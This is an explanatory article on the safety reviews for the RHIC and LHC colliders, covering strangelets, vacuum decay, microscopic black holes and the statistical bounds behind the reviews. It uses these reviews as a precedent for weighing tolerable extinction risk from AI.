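# Particle collider catastrophe assessments as a precedent for tolerable extinction risk from AI

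## The colliders, the feared accidents and the comparison with AI

Particle collider catastrophe assessments are reviews in which physicists examined whether a new accelerator could destroy the Earth. The best known concern the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Reviewers reported on RHIC in 1999 and on the LHC in 2003 and 2008, and each time concluded that the machine was safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent agreed that the true risk at RHIC was probably small or zero, but he complained that nobody seemed ever to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

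### The two machines

Colliders are a rare type of particle accelerator that can steer two beams into each other, as Science News notes in *The only U.S. particle collider shuts down*. A head-on collision uses the energy far more efficiently than firing one beam at a stationary target. Physicists measure these energies in electronvolts, usually in billions (GeV) or trillions (TeV). The LHC's design called for collisions between protons carrying 7 TeV each. According to the 2008 safety report, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a proton striking another at rest would need about 100,000 TeV to produce an equally violent collision. Some cosmic rays, which are natural particles that reach the Earth from space, carry that much energy or more.

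RHIC's best-known collisions were between gold nuclei, each made of 79 protons and 118 neutrons. Two beams of nuclei circled a 3.8-kilometre ring in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light. Each proton or neutron carried 100 GeV, so a gold-gold collision involved about 40 TeV in all. The aim was to melt the protons and neutrons into quarks and the gluons that bind them, recreating the state of matter just after the Big Bang. The LHC, whose ring is 26.7 kilometres around, collides lead nuclei as well as protons. Its design energy for lead is about 2.8 TeV per proton or neutron, 28 times RHIC's.

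These energies are tiny by everyday standards. Ellis and colleagues liken a proton collision at the LHC to two mosquitoes colliding. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' 1999 *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* remarks that if total energy were what mattered, hitting a fastball would be more dangerous than a RHIC collision. Something new could happen because the energy is packed into a very small volume. Gold collisions are also new in that hundreds of quarks collide at once.

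At the end of 2026, both machines are off. RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February, after 25 runs, as Brookhaven National Laboratory announced in *A Smashing Success* (2026). Its tunnel will house a successor, the Electron-Ion Collider, which is expected to cost $2.8 billion and start running by the mid-2030s, according to Physics Today's *A collider conversion* (2026). On 27 June, protons circulated in the LHC for the last time before its upgrade, according to CERN Courier's *One last dance* (2026). CERN plans to restart it in 2030 with up to ten times the collision rate of the original design.

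### The three feared accidents

The first fear was of strangelets. Ordinary matter contains up and down quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks, which are heavier. A dangerous strangelet would be negatively charged and last long enough to come to rest in the surrounding material, where it would attract a positively charged atomic nucleus and absorb part of it. This would make the strangelet positive, but it could then capture electrons, become negative again and attract another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth once it had started, and they gave the scenario most of their attention. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because electrons would surround and shield it, as they do an ordinary nucleus.

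Vacuum decay would be worse, because it would not stop at the Earth. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in more than one state, as water can be liquid or ice. If the present state is not the one with the lowest energy, a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The RHIC reviewers conceded that theory alone could not unequivocally rule this out. They relied on the cosmic-ray argument, the inference that collisions are safe because nature has long made similar or more energetic ones without visible disaster. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe from which effects could have reached us.

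Microscopic black holes became the main worry at the LHC. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, neither collider could make one. According to its reviewers, RHIC fell short of the necessary concentration of mass by at least 22 orders of magnitude. But some speculative theories give space extra dimensions, and in a few of these gravity becomes strong at about the LHC's energy. Even if the LHC made a black hole, physicists expect that one so small would evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. The fear was that one would fail to evaporate, settle inside the Earth and keep swallowing matter. Ellis and colleagues reported broad agreement among physicists that Hawking radiation is real, but acknowledged that no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect it directly.

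### From a letters page to the courts

According to the historian Robert Crease in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SBU Professor, Historian, Puts "Doomsday" Scenarios in Perspective*, scientists first discussed the possible dangers of making "abnormal matter" in a collider at a conference in 1974, before either machine existed. The public controversy began with a Scientific American article about RHIC in March 1999. In July the magazine printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who asked whether the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Wagner had calculated that RHIC's energy was too low for this, but he added that his calculations might be wrong.

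The magazine asked Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to reply. Smith (1999) reposted the text of the exchange under the heading *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?*. In a reply meant to reassure readers, Wilczek dismissed the black holes but raised another possible danger, strangelets, which Wagner had not mentioned. He wrote that one might worry about an "ice-9"-type transition, an allusion to Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a form of ice freezes all the water it touches. He judged this implausible too.

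On 18 July the Sunday Times of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, answered the next day that there was "no chance" of RHIC causing a disaster, as Physics World reported in *Newspaper heightens collider fears*. Wong says in *The Safety of Strangelets* that Marburger called in a team of physicists after the wave of newspaper stories, but Brookhaven National Laboratory's staff bulletin, *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999), reports that the committee was already forming when the Sunday Times story came out. Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chaired the four-member committee, which included Wilczek. Brookhaven published their report on 6 October, with a *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios"* (1999) in which Jaffe said that there were "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe.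 An attempt to stop RHIC in federal court failed, and collisions began in the summer of 2000.

The LHC went through the same sequence with a larger audience. CERN had commissioned a safety study in 2003. As the start-up approached, its management asked five physicists to update the study, and they reported in June 2008. Wagner and Luis Sancho had already sued in Hawaii that March. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), listed the accidents they alleged: a runaway strangelet, a black hole, and a chain reaction set off by a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole. Other opponents, among them the German biochemist Otto Rössler, asked the European Court of Human Rights to block the launch, but the court refused (Swissinfo, *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*). More than a billion people watched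 the machine start on 10 September 2008. The law professor Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), found that no lawsuit had got past the jurisdictional hurdles to a ruling on the danger itself.

### Bounds, estimates and units

Most of the numbers in this debate are upper bounds, meaning that the probability is no higher than the number given but may be far lower, or zero. An estimate is a best guess at the probability itself. The two are easy to confuse because both are written as "one in so many million".

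Physicists used the rate at which stars explode to derive an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, on the probability of a strangelet disaster during RHIC's planned ten years of operation. Kent multiplied this by the roughly six billion people then alive to get an upper bound of 120 expected deaths. Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe times the number of people it would kill. RHIC would almost certainly kill nobody and had at most a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone, so 120 was never a likely death toll.

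Whether that is good enough depends on the tolerable probability (Kent says "acceptable"), which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which an activity may go ahead. If a society would accept one expected death from the experiment, the tolerable probability is one in six billion, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound is 120 times higher, so it cannot show whether RHIC meets this standard, since the true probability could still be zero. When a bound is the only reassurance offered, Kent asks whether we would be happy to proceed if the probability were exactly at the bound. Jaffe and colleagues declined to say what limit would be acceptable and rested their case on physical theory.

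Units cause as much trouble as definitions. Some figures in this literature apply to a single collision, some to a whole experimental programme and some to a year. If each of *n* collisions has the same small probability *p* of causing a disaster, independently of the rest, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is very close to *n* × *p* as long as the product is well below one. The RHIC reviewers assumed 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over ten years, so the bound from exploding stars converts as follows:

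| Unit | Bound on the probability | Bound on expected deaths (six billion people) |
|---|---|---|
| One gold collision | 10⁻¹⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ten-year programme | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| One year of the programme | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 12 |

The physicists who derived this bound wrongly inferred that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, as Kent pointed out. That period contains 50 million ten-year programmes. At a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ each, the expected number of disasters is one, so the bound allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

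A figure for a whole programme also goes out of date if the programme grows. RHIC ran for a quarter of a century instead of ten years, and WSHU (2026), a public radio station, puts its total at over 300 trillion collisions, about 1,500 times the number of gold collisions in the review. That total includes protons and other light nuclei as well as gold, so the bound does not simply rise 1,500-fold, but the 1999 figure describes a smaller experiment than the one Brookhaven ran.

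### Why people now compare AI with the colliders

In 2009, Johnson wrote about the LHC partly to give judges tools for the next doomsday case, and he named "artificially intelligent machines" among the technologies that might lead to one. AI extinction risk remained a specialist topic until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

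Axios observed that almost nobody would accept such odds from an aircraft, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But a failed aircraft or reactor does not end the species, so a limit designed for accidents of that size may not be suitable for extinction. The colliders are one of the few cases in which people quantified the risk of extinction before switching a machine on.

Hubinger's figure is more than five million times larger than the 2 × 10⁻⁸ for RHIC, and both cover ten years. But his is an estimate, while the RHIC figure is an upper bound on a probability that the reviewers believed to be negligible. If that bound is correct, his estimate exceeds the actual RHIC probability by at least the same factor.

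## The RHIC review: strangelets, the Moon and exploding stars

Jaffe and colleagues defended RHIC on theoretical grounds, arguing that dangerous strangelets should not exist and that a collider could not make one even if they did. They also used the cosmic-ray argument. They considered the theory decisive, but the probabilities that people later argued about came mostly from the cosmic-ray argument.

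### Four conditions for a dangerous strangelet

A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if four separate things were true.

Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk. No two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so packing more of them into a lump forces the extra ones into higher energy levels. A third type of quark provides a new set of low levels. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that the energy saved might outweigh the strange quark's extra mass and make strange matter more stable than ordinary nuclei. (Ordinary nuclei would still survive, because many of their quarks would have to change type at the same moment.) But calculations indicate that the net force between quarks tends to push strange matter apart, and the reviewers thought stability unlikely, though not impossible. Physicists had also searched ordinary material for strangelets, which would look like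 abnormally heavy isotopes, and astronomers had looked for stars made of strange matter, but neither group found any.

Small lumps would also have to last, since a collision cannot make a large one. A strangelet would have surface tension, as a water droplet does, and the surface would add proportionally more energy to smaller lumps, making them less stable. Models disfavour strangelets of fewer than about 10 to 30 baryons (particles made of three quarks, such as protons and neutrons). A strangelet would have to survive for about 10⁻⁷ seconds to come to rest before decaying, but the reviewers estimated that one unstable enough to shed baryons would usually decay in less than 10⁻⁸ seconds.

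The strangelet would also need a negative charge. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks have no net charge. Because strange quarks are heavier, a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them, which would make it positive. Strong enough forces between the quarks could make it negative, but the same forces would unbind the strange matter, so it is hard for a strangelet to be both negative and stable. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, added that even a positive strangelet would not be harmless inside the Sun, where gravitational pressure would overcome the electrical repulsion that protects ordinary matter on Earth. Kent therefore advised care with old detector parts, which might end up in a spacecraft bound for the Sun.

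Finally, a collision would have to produce such an object, and the reviewers thought this was the hardest condition to meet. A strangelet is cold and dense, while the debris of a gold collision is at least ten times too hot for one to form. The reviewers repeat a comparison that likens producing a strangelet this way to making an ice cube in a furnace.

They also put numbers on it. In the coalescence model, particles flying out of the collision clump together, and each addition makes the clump rarer. Data from earlier experiments suggest that every extra baryon multiplies the yield by about 0.02 and every strange quark by a further 0.2 or less. Nearly every collision makes a deuteron, which has two baryons. A strangelet with 20 baryons and a charge of −1 needs 18 more baryons and 22 strange quarks:

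0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision

Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ planned collisions, that comes to a probability of 2 × 10⁻³⁵. This figure should not be taken literally, because such estimates depend heavily on the model. For a strangelet that is slightly easier to produce, with 20 baryons and a charge of +2, the first version of the review gives one in 10⁴³ collisions from the coalescence model and one in 2 × 10²⁷ from a thermal model, which assumes that the debris reaches equilibrium before it flies apart. These estimates differ by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁵, but both make production at RHIC negligible. The reviewers trusted theory here only because the margin was so many orders of magnitude wide.

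One proposed mechanism for producing strangelets, strangeness distillation, does not become less effective as energy rises. It requires a hot plasma that has a surplus of baryons and cools slowly by evaporation from its surface, leaving strange quarks behind. Earlier experiments at CERN indicated that the plasma expands and cools rapidly. The reviewers also expected fewer surplus baryons at RHIC's higher energy.

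Later measurements support the review's arguments about strangelets. In 2008 Ellis and colleagues reported that the particles produced at RHIC fitted the thermal picture, in which strangelets become rarer as energy rises. *Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider* reports no strangelets in 61 million of RHIC's most head-on gold collisions. *Search for Strange Quark Matter Produced in Relativistic Heavy Ion Collisions* reports none in about 30 billion collisions at the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older Brookhaven accelerator that fired gold nuclei at a stationary target.

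Searches of this size cannot establish safety by themselves. In *Negatively Charged Strangelet Search using the E864 Spectrometer at the AGS*, Van Buren used part of the AGS data to derive a limit of about 10⁻⁸ per head-on collision for strangelets with a charge of −1. If the same limit applied to the most head-on tenth of RHIC's planned collisions, it would still allow 200 strangelets. Far more collisions have occurred in nature than in these searches.

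### The lunar bound

The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its iron-rich surface directly. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei carrying at least 10 GeV per nucleon (proton or neutron) strike it about 5 × 10¹² times a second. They assumed that 1.2% of the surface atoms are iron, which gives 6 × 10¹⁰ iron-iron collisions a second. RHIC's planned ten-year total is less than four seconds' worth of these collisions. Over the Moon's five billion years, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ seconds, the total is roughly 10²⁸.

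But a strangelet made on the Moon would probably not last long enough to do damage. The cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, so the debris keeps flying forward, and a fast strangelet would break up when it hit other nuclei in the soil. At RHIC the two beams have equal and opposite momentum, and a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. For one with 20 baryons and a single negative charge, the reviewers' formula for the chance of stopping intact is

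exp[−350(γ − 1)]

where γ is the Lorentz factor, which equals 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as it approaches the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light the chance is about 17%. At half the speed of light it is around 10⁻²⁴.

Nobody knows how many strangelets would be slow enough to survive on the Moon. The reviewers assumed that production falls towards the slowest speeds as a power *a* of the rapidity, a measure of speed, and they tried values of *a* from 1 to 4. The fraction surviving on the Moon ranged from 3 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁸. Some strangelets would also break up at RHIC, and between 0.8% and 2% would survive there. The bound depends on the lunar fraction divided by the RHIC fraction. In the worst case, *a* = 4, this ratio is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the reviewers used a suppression factor of 10⁻⁶.

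Let *p* be the probability that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet that survives. If lunar collisions are equally likely to make them, the expected number of surviving dangerous strangelets on the Moon so far is 10²⁸ × 10⁻⁶ × *p*, or 10²² *p*. If *p* were much above 10⁻²², the Moon would almost certainly have turned into strange matter by now. Multiplying 10⁻²² by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the probability of a catastrophe over ten years.

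This treats iron at 10 GeV, which is roughly the AGS's energy, as a fair substitute for gold at RHIC. To match RHIC's energy, a cosmic ray hitting a stationary nucleus would need about 20 TeV per nucleon, and such rays are rarer by a factor of several hundred thousand. Very heavy nuclei, which the reviewers group together as "gold", are about 100,000 times rarer than iron. Being stricter about either the energy or the nucleus therefore weakens the bound:

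| Lunar collisions taken as equivalent to RHIC's | Number in five billion years | Number after the suppression factor | Bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

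The rows use the same suppression factor and differ only in the assumption about which natural collisions are as likely as RHIC's to make a strangelet. In the last row, the Moon has had only as many effective collisions as were planned at RHIC, so the calculation shows only that the probability is below 1, which is no bound.

The reviewers took the first row very seriously, because theory favours strangelet production at lower energies and they saw no important difference between iron and gold. This is reasonable, but it makes the strongest lunar bound depend on some of the theory it is supposed to back up. Kent noted that none of the lunar bounds applies if only collisions between two gold-like nuclei make dangerous strangelets, and also asked why *a* should stop at 4. Going from 3 to 4 cuts the relative survival rate by a factor of about 80, so a value of 5 would probably weaken the bound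 in every row considerably.

### The supernova bound

Three physicists outside the committee, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), tried to avoid relying on any theory of how strangelets form. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, they made the most pessimistic choice at each step. They assumed that strangelets form only when very heavy nuclei collide at RHIC's energy or above, and that the strangelets always emerge at rest relative to the centre of the collision.

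The lunar argument fails under the last assumption. When a cosmic ray of the right energy hits a stationary nucleus, the collision's centre of mass moves forward with a Lorentz factor of about 100. With that value, the reviewers' formula gives a strangelet a survival probability of roughly 10^-15,000. At RHIC the centre of mass is stationary, so every strangelet would come out slowly.

Dar and colleagues therefore looked for a natural collider, and found one in the space between the stars:

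1. Cosmic rays occasionally hit each other. A few meet almost head-on with nearly equal energies, and a strangelet from such a collision would move at less than a tenth of the speed of light. Thin interstellar gas would bring it to rest within about five million years.
2. Over the galaxy's ten billion years, these collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre.
3. A star like the Sun forms from gas that once filled about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain 10¹⁶ *p* strangelets on average.
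4. A strangelet would convert the star and release about 100 times the energy of a supernova's light and motion. A typical galaxy has 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars. Spread over ten billion years, that makes 2.5 × 10¹⁶ *p* explosions a year.
5. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy. Dar and colleagues argued that they could not have overlooked a new kind of explosion half as common as that, or 2.5 × 10⁻³ a year. Hence *p* is below 10⁻¹⁹.

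Multiplying the limit per collision by the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years of RHIC gives the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If strangelets consumed stars slowly instead of blowing them up, the extra light would still be detectable, and the bound would be the same or, on the most pessimistic assumptions, 100 times weaker.

Jaffe and colleagues thought this far too cautious. If iron counts as well as gold, and AGS energies as well as RHIC's, they put the bound nearer 10⁻²¹. The worst-case method also weakens quickly as machines become more powerful. For lead collisions at the LHC, Dar and colleagues found a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller than RHIC's, and they recommended finding better arguments before that experiment began. A reduction that large would raise the 2 × 10⁻⁸ bound to about one in a thousand.

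Wagner and Kent pointed out in correspondence with the committee that the supernova argument has a gap even for RHIC. If a strangelet lived longer than 10⁻⁷ seconds but far less than the millions of years that a star takes to form, one made in space would decay harmlessly before any star could sweep it up, while one made at RHIC could stop in nearby matter and become stable as it grew. The supernova record would then provide no evidence that RHIC was safe. The reviewers called the scenario "highly contrived", since 10⁻⁷ seconds was near the top of their range for such decays and a strangelet that lasted so long would be especially hard to make.

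The Moon covers this gap, because a strangelet made in lunar rock has as much time to react as one made at RHIC. To escape both bounds, strangelets would have to be short-lived and also have some property that prevents them from destroying the Moon, such as forming only at rest or only when two gold nuclei collide. The reviewers accepted that no purely empirical limit would apply to such strangelets. They replied that making an assumption to get around a bound does not make a disaster more likely. That is right, and it is why they relied on the theory.

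Kent thought the speed limit for survival was an even weaker point. The bound varies with the inverse cube of that speed, so it would be eight times weaker if strangelets broke up at a twentieth of the speed of light instead of a tenth. Strangelets might also become harmless when they absorb hydrogen, which is most of the matter they would meet in space, but grow when they meet the heavier nuclei around a collider.

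The bounds also rise in proportion to the number of collisions, and RHIC ran for longer and at a higher collision rate than planned. The 2004 gold run that Abelev and colleagues searched already had five times the design collision rate. According to *sPHENIX Status* (Reed and Belmont, 2025), a single detector recorded 41.57 billion gold collisions in RHIC's final gold run, a fifth of the total the reviewers had assumed for RHIC's whole life.

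### The bound on vacuum decay

The cosmic-ray argument is simpler for vacuum decay because it needs no assumptions about how debris slows down. No natural collision whose effects could have reached us by now has triggered vacuum decay.

In *How stable is our vacuum?*, Hut and Rees (1983) counted about 100,000 cosmic-ray collisions at energies of 10¹¹ GeV and above, which is millions of times the LHC's energy. Those collisions were between single particles. Heavy nuclei needed a separate count, because many quarks colliding together might have effects that a single pair could not. In *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, the Russian physicist Lev Okun recalls reassuring himself that every kind of collision must have happened in the early universe, only to meet the objection that nobody had collided two lead nuclei.

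The famous figure of 10⁴⁷, the number of collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy per nucleon or above, answers that objection. The RHIC reviewers credit it to Hut and Rees, but Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that he extended the work to heavy nuclei on his own, in a 1984 paper. Dividing RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by 10⁴⁷ gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability of vacuum decay. If only gold counts, both nuclei must belong to the group that is 100,000 times rarer than iron, so the count falls by a factor of 10¹⁰ and the bound loosens to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. That is still a quadrillion times tighter than the best lunar bound on strangelets.

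Physicists now have a more specific reason to think that the vacuum could decay. According to Strumia's *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023), the energy of the Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass, seems to become unstable at very high field values. But to trigger the decay, a collision would have to put roughly a thousand Higgs bosons in the same place, which is exponentially unlikely. Strumia adds that the usual counts of natural collisions include only those in open space. The number is probably tens of orders of magnitude higher in the places that produce cosmic rays.

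### The first version and the revision

Jaffe and colleagues issued the review in October 1999 and revised it in May 2000, after criticism from Kent. The verdict stayed the same, but the argument changed. In the first version, they wrote that existing evidence, theory or both firmly excluded a catastrophe, and they treated the cosmic-ray results as ample reassurance. In the revision, they based the verdict on established physical laws and said the empirical bounds were not central.

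The lunar results had looked better in 1999 partly because of how the reviewers expressed them. They assumed that RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet and estimated how many the Moon would then have been exposed to. After allowing for break-up, the answers for the four rows of the table were 5 × 10⁹, 10⁴, 5 × 10⁴ and 0.1. The reviewers described the second and third as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent converted the first three into upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. The reviewers had therefore described as comfortable a result that allowed up to a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The revised bounds are ten times tighter because the reviewers now allowed for strangelets breaking up at RHIC as well as on the Moon, which changed the suppression factor from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶.

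Two other reassurances in the first version were too strong. In the main text, the reviewers claimed a safety factor of 10¹⁷, which is roughly the number of lunar collisions divided by the number at RHIC. This ignores the break-up of strangelets, although in their own appendix they allowed for it to reduce the number surviving by a factor of up to ten million. They also described the supernova limit on *p* as 10⁸ times below "the value required for the safety of RHIC". That value, 5 × 10⁻¹², would hardly make RHIC safe, because RHIC would then be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, which implies a 63% chance of making at least one.

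The first version also contains a numerical error. After the words "We know with certainty", its main text gives the rate of iron-iron collisions on the Moon as 2 × 10¹³ a second. Over five billion years that would make about 3 × 10³⁰ collisions, some 300 times the total of 10²⁸ in the next sentence. The stated rate is also four times the rate at which iron nuclei of that energy hit the Moon at all, according to the appendix. The appendix formula gives 6 × 10¹⁰ collisions a second, which matches the total of 10²⁸ and is the figure in the revision. The error did not affect the bounds, because the reviewers calculated them from the total.

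In the revision, the reviewers removed the claim of a comfortable margin and, for the first time, declined to name an acceptable probability. They also conceded that the strangelet searches at earlier accelerators had involved too few collisions to show that RHIC was safe. Kent considered the revision an adequate scientific response, though he still thought the bounds were too weak for a risk of this size. But the revision got much less publicity than the original. In April 2003, nearly three years after the first collisions, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the 1999 version.

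## The LHC review: black holes that might not evaporate

The 1999 reviewers could dismiss black holes at RHIC because, under Einstein's theory, the collider could not come close to making them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) explains how this argument stopped being enough for the LHC. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could make black holes, perhaps as many as one a second. CERN's first safety study, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), answered that they would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation. But as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out, physicists had also proposed using these black holes to test whether Hawking radiation exists, and critics asked whether a safety case could simply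 assume that it does.

In 2008, Ellis and colleagues also considered what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. They took their answer from a much longer paper, Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN theorist, was also one of the five reviewers.

### Counting natural collisions

Every second, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays energetic enough to match a proton collision at the LHC (10¹⁷ electronvolts or more) hit each square centimetre of the Earth. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and its age of 4.5 billion years is 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. The total so far is therefore

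5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²² impacts

The LHC's designers planned for about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of its two main detectors. Ellis and colleagues conclude that nature has already carried out about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, which makes a billion programmes there, and the stars of the visible universe bring the total to about 10³¹. (On its public page, CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, the laboratory gives "about a million" for the Earth, ten times the reviewers' figure.)

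This count treats every cosmic ray as a proton. A heavier nucleus divides its energy among its protons and neutrons, so it needs more energy to produce an equally violent collision. Giddings and Mangano correct for this by dividing the total by the number of protons and neutrons in the nucleus. If all the cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which have 56 protons and neutrons, about 2 × 10²⁰ collisions would remain, still roughly a thousand times the LHC's planned total.

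The number of past cosmic-ray collisions is enough to address the risk of vacuum decay, as it was at RHIC. The same argument works for magnetic monopoles, which could destroy protons according to some theories, because their magnetic charge is so large that the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays made.

Black holes are harder to rule out this way because, as with strangelets on the Moon, the products of a cosmic-ray collision keep moving forward. A 14 TeV black hole, the heaviest the LHC could make, would emerge from such a collision with a Lorentz factor of at least 7,000. If it had no electric charge, it would interact with matter only through gravity and pass through the Earth into space.

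Most black holes made at the LHC would fly away too, because the quarks that collide seldom carry equal shares of their protons' momentum. But a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them, and the Earth's survival under cosmic rays is no evidence that those would be harmless.

### Evaporation, charge and growth

Giddings and Mangano closed this gap with a series of arguments, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have failed. A black hole could threaten the Earth only if all of them failed.

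They first argue that a black hole would evaporate. In quantum theory, a heavy object decays unless a conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. A black hole made from quarks has no conserved quantity that the quarks lacked, so it should be able to turn back into ordinary particles, in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. This argument does not depend on Hawking's derivation of evaporation. Giddings and Mangano concede that his original derivation used assumptions that are apparently invalid, but other physicists have since reached the same result without them.

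Even if the black holes were stable, most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that make them are charged. Matter slows a charged black hole much as it slows any other fast charged particle. The Earth would stop those of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop even those well above 100 TeV. If the LHC could make such objects, billions of them would have collected in the Earth and the Sun by now, with no visible effect.

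A black hole might avoid this by shedding its charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of charged particles. But this mechanism rests on much the same quantum physics as Hawking radiation, so a black hole that cannot evaporate probably cannot discharge either. Giddings and Mangano saw one possible exception. The Schwinger mechanism operates outside the horizon, while Hawking radiation involves both sides of it, so some unknown effect at the horizon might prevent evaporation but not discharge. They knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but could not strictly rule it out.

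That leaves black holes that are both stable and neutral. One trapped in the Earth would start out much smaller than an atomic nucleus and grow by absorbing particles that came close. Its growth would depend on the size of the extra dimensions, because gravity is unusually strong only at distances shorter than that size.

If spacetime has eight or more dimensions, counting time as one, the extra ones are smaller than an atom, so ordinary weak gravity would take over before the black hole could pull in whole atoms. After 100 billion years it would still weigh less than a million tonnes. With seven dimensions, consuming the Earth would take at least 6 billion years, longer than the Sun has left. With five or six, it might take only tens or hundreds of thousands of years. These are minimum times, because Giddings and Mangano treated the Earth's interior as a fluid that falls freely into the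 black hole. Even so, they called the times for five or six dimensions "too short to provide comfortable constraints".

### White dwarfs and neutron stars

For these cases they looked at white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. If the LHC can make stable, neutral black holes, cosmic rays must also make them on white dwarfs, and a white dwarf is dense enough to stop the black holes.

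The column density is the mass per square centimetre along a black hole's path. Through the Earth's diameter, it is about 7 × 10⁹ grams per square centimetre. Through a white dwarf with the Sun's mass, it is 1.3 × 10¹⁶, almost two million times as much, and through one 20% heavier it is 3.8 × 10¹⁶. The table gives Giddings and Mangano's results for different numbers of dimensions.

| Dimensions, including time | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Column density needed to stop a 14 TeV black hole (g/cm²) | Time to consume a white dwarf |
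|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (fastest case) | 300,000 years | 7 × 10¹⁴ | Decades |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | Up to a few thousand years |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Up to 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | At least 4 × 10¹⁶ | Too little matter to stop it |

In the six-dimensional case, for example, Giddings and Mangano assumed that all high-energy cosmic rays are iron nuclei, which make far fewer black holes than protons do. They also considered the heaviest black holes, which are the rarest and the hardest to stop. Under these assumptions, cosmic rays hitting a white dwarf with a radius of 5,400 kilometres would produce 21,000 black holes every million years. About a tenth of them, or 2,100, would head almost straight for the centre and so cross enough matter to stop. A single one of these would destroy the star within a few thousand years.

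The star must also have a weak magnetic field. In a strong field, an approaching nucleus radiates away so much energy that it hits the star with too little to make a black hole. Giddings and Mangano named eight known white dwarfs with suitable masses and fields. Four are roughly 100 to 150 million years old, and the others are at least a billion. The mass of the oldest is in dispute, but in the five- and six-dimensional cases even the youngest would be old enough.

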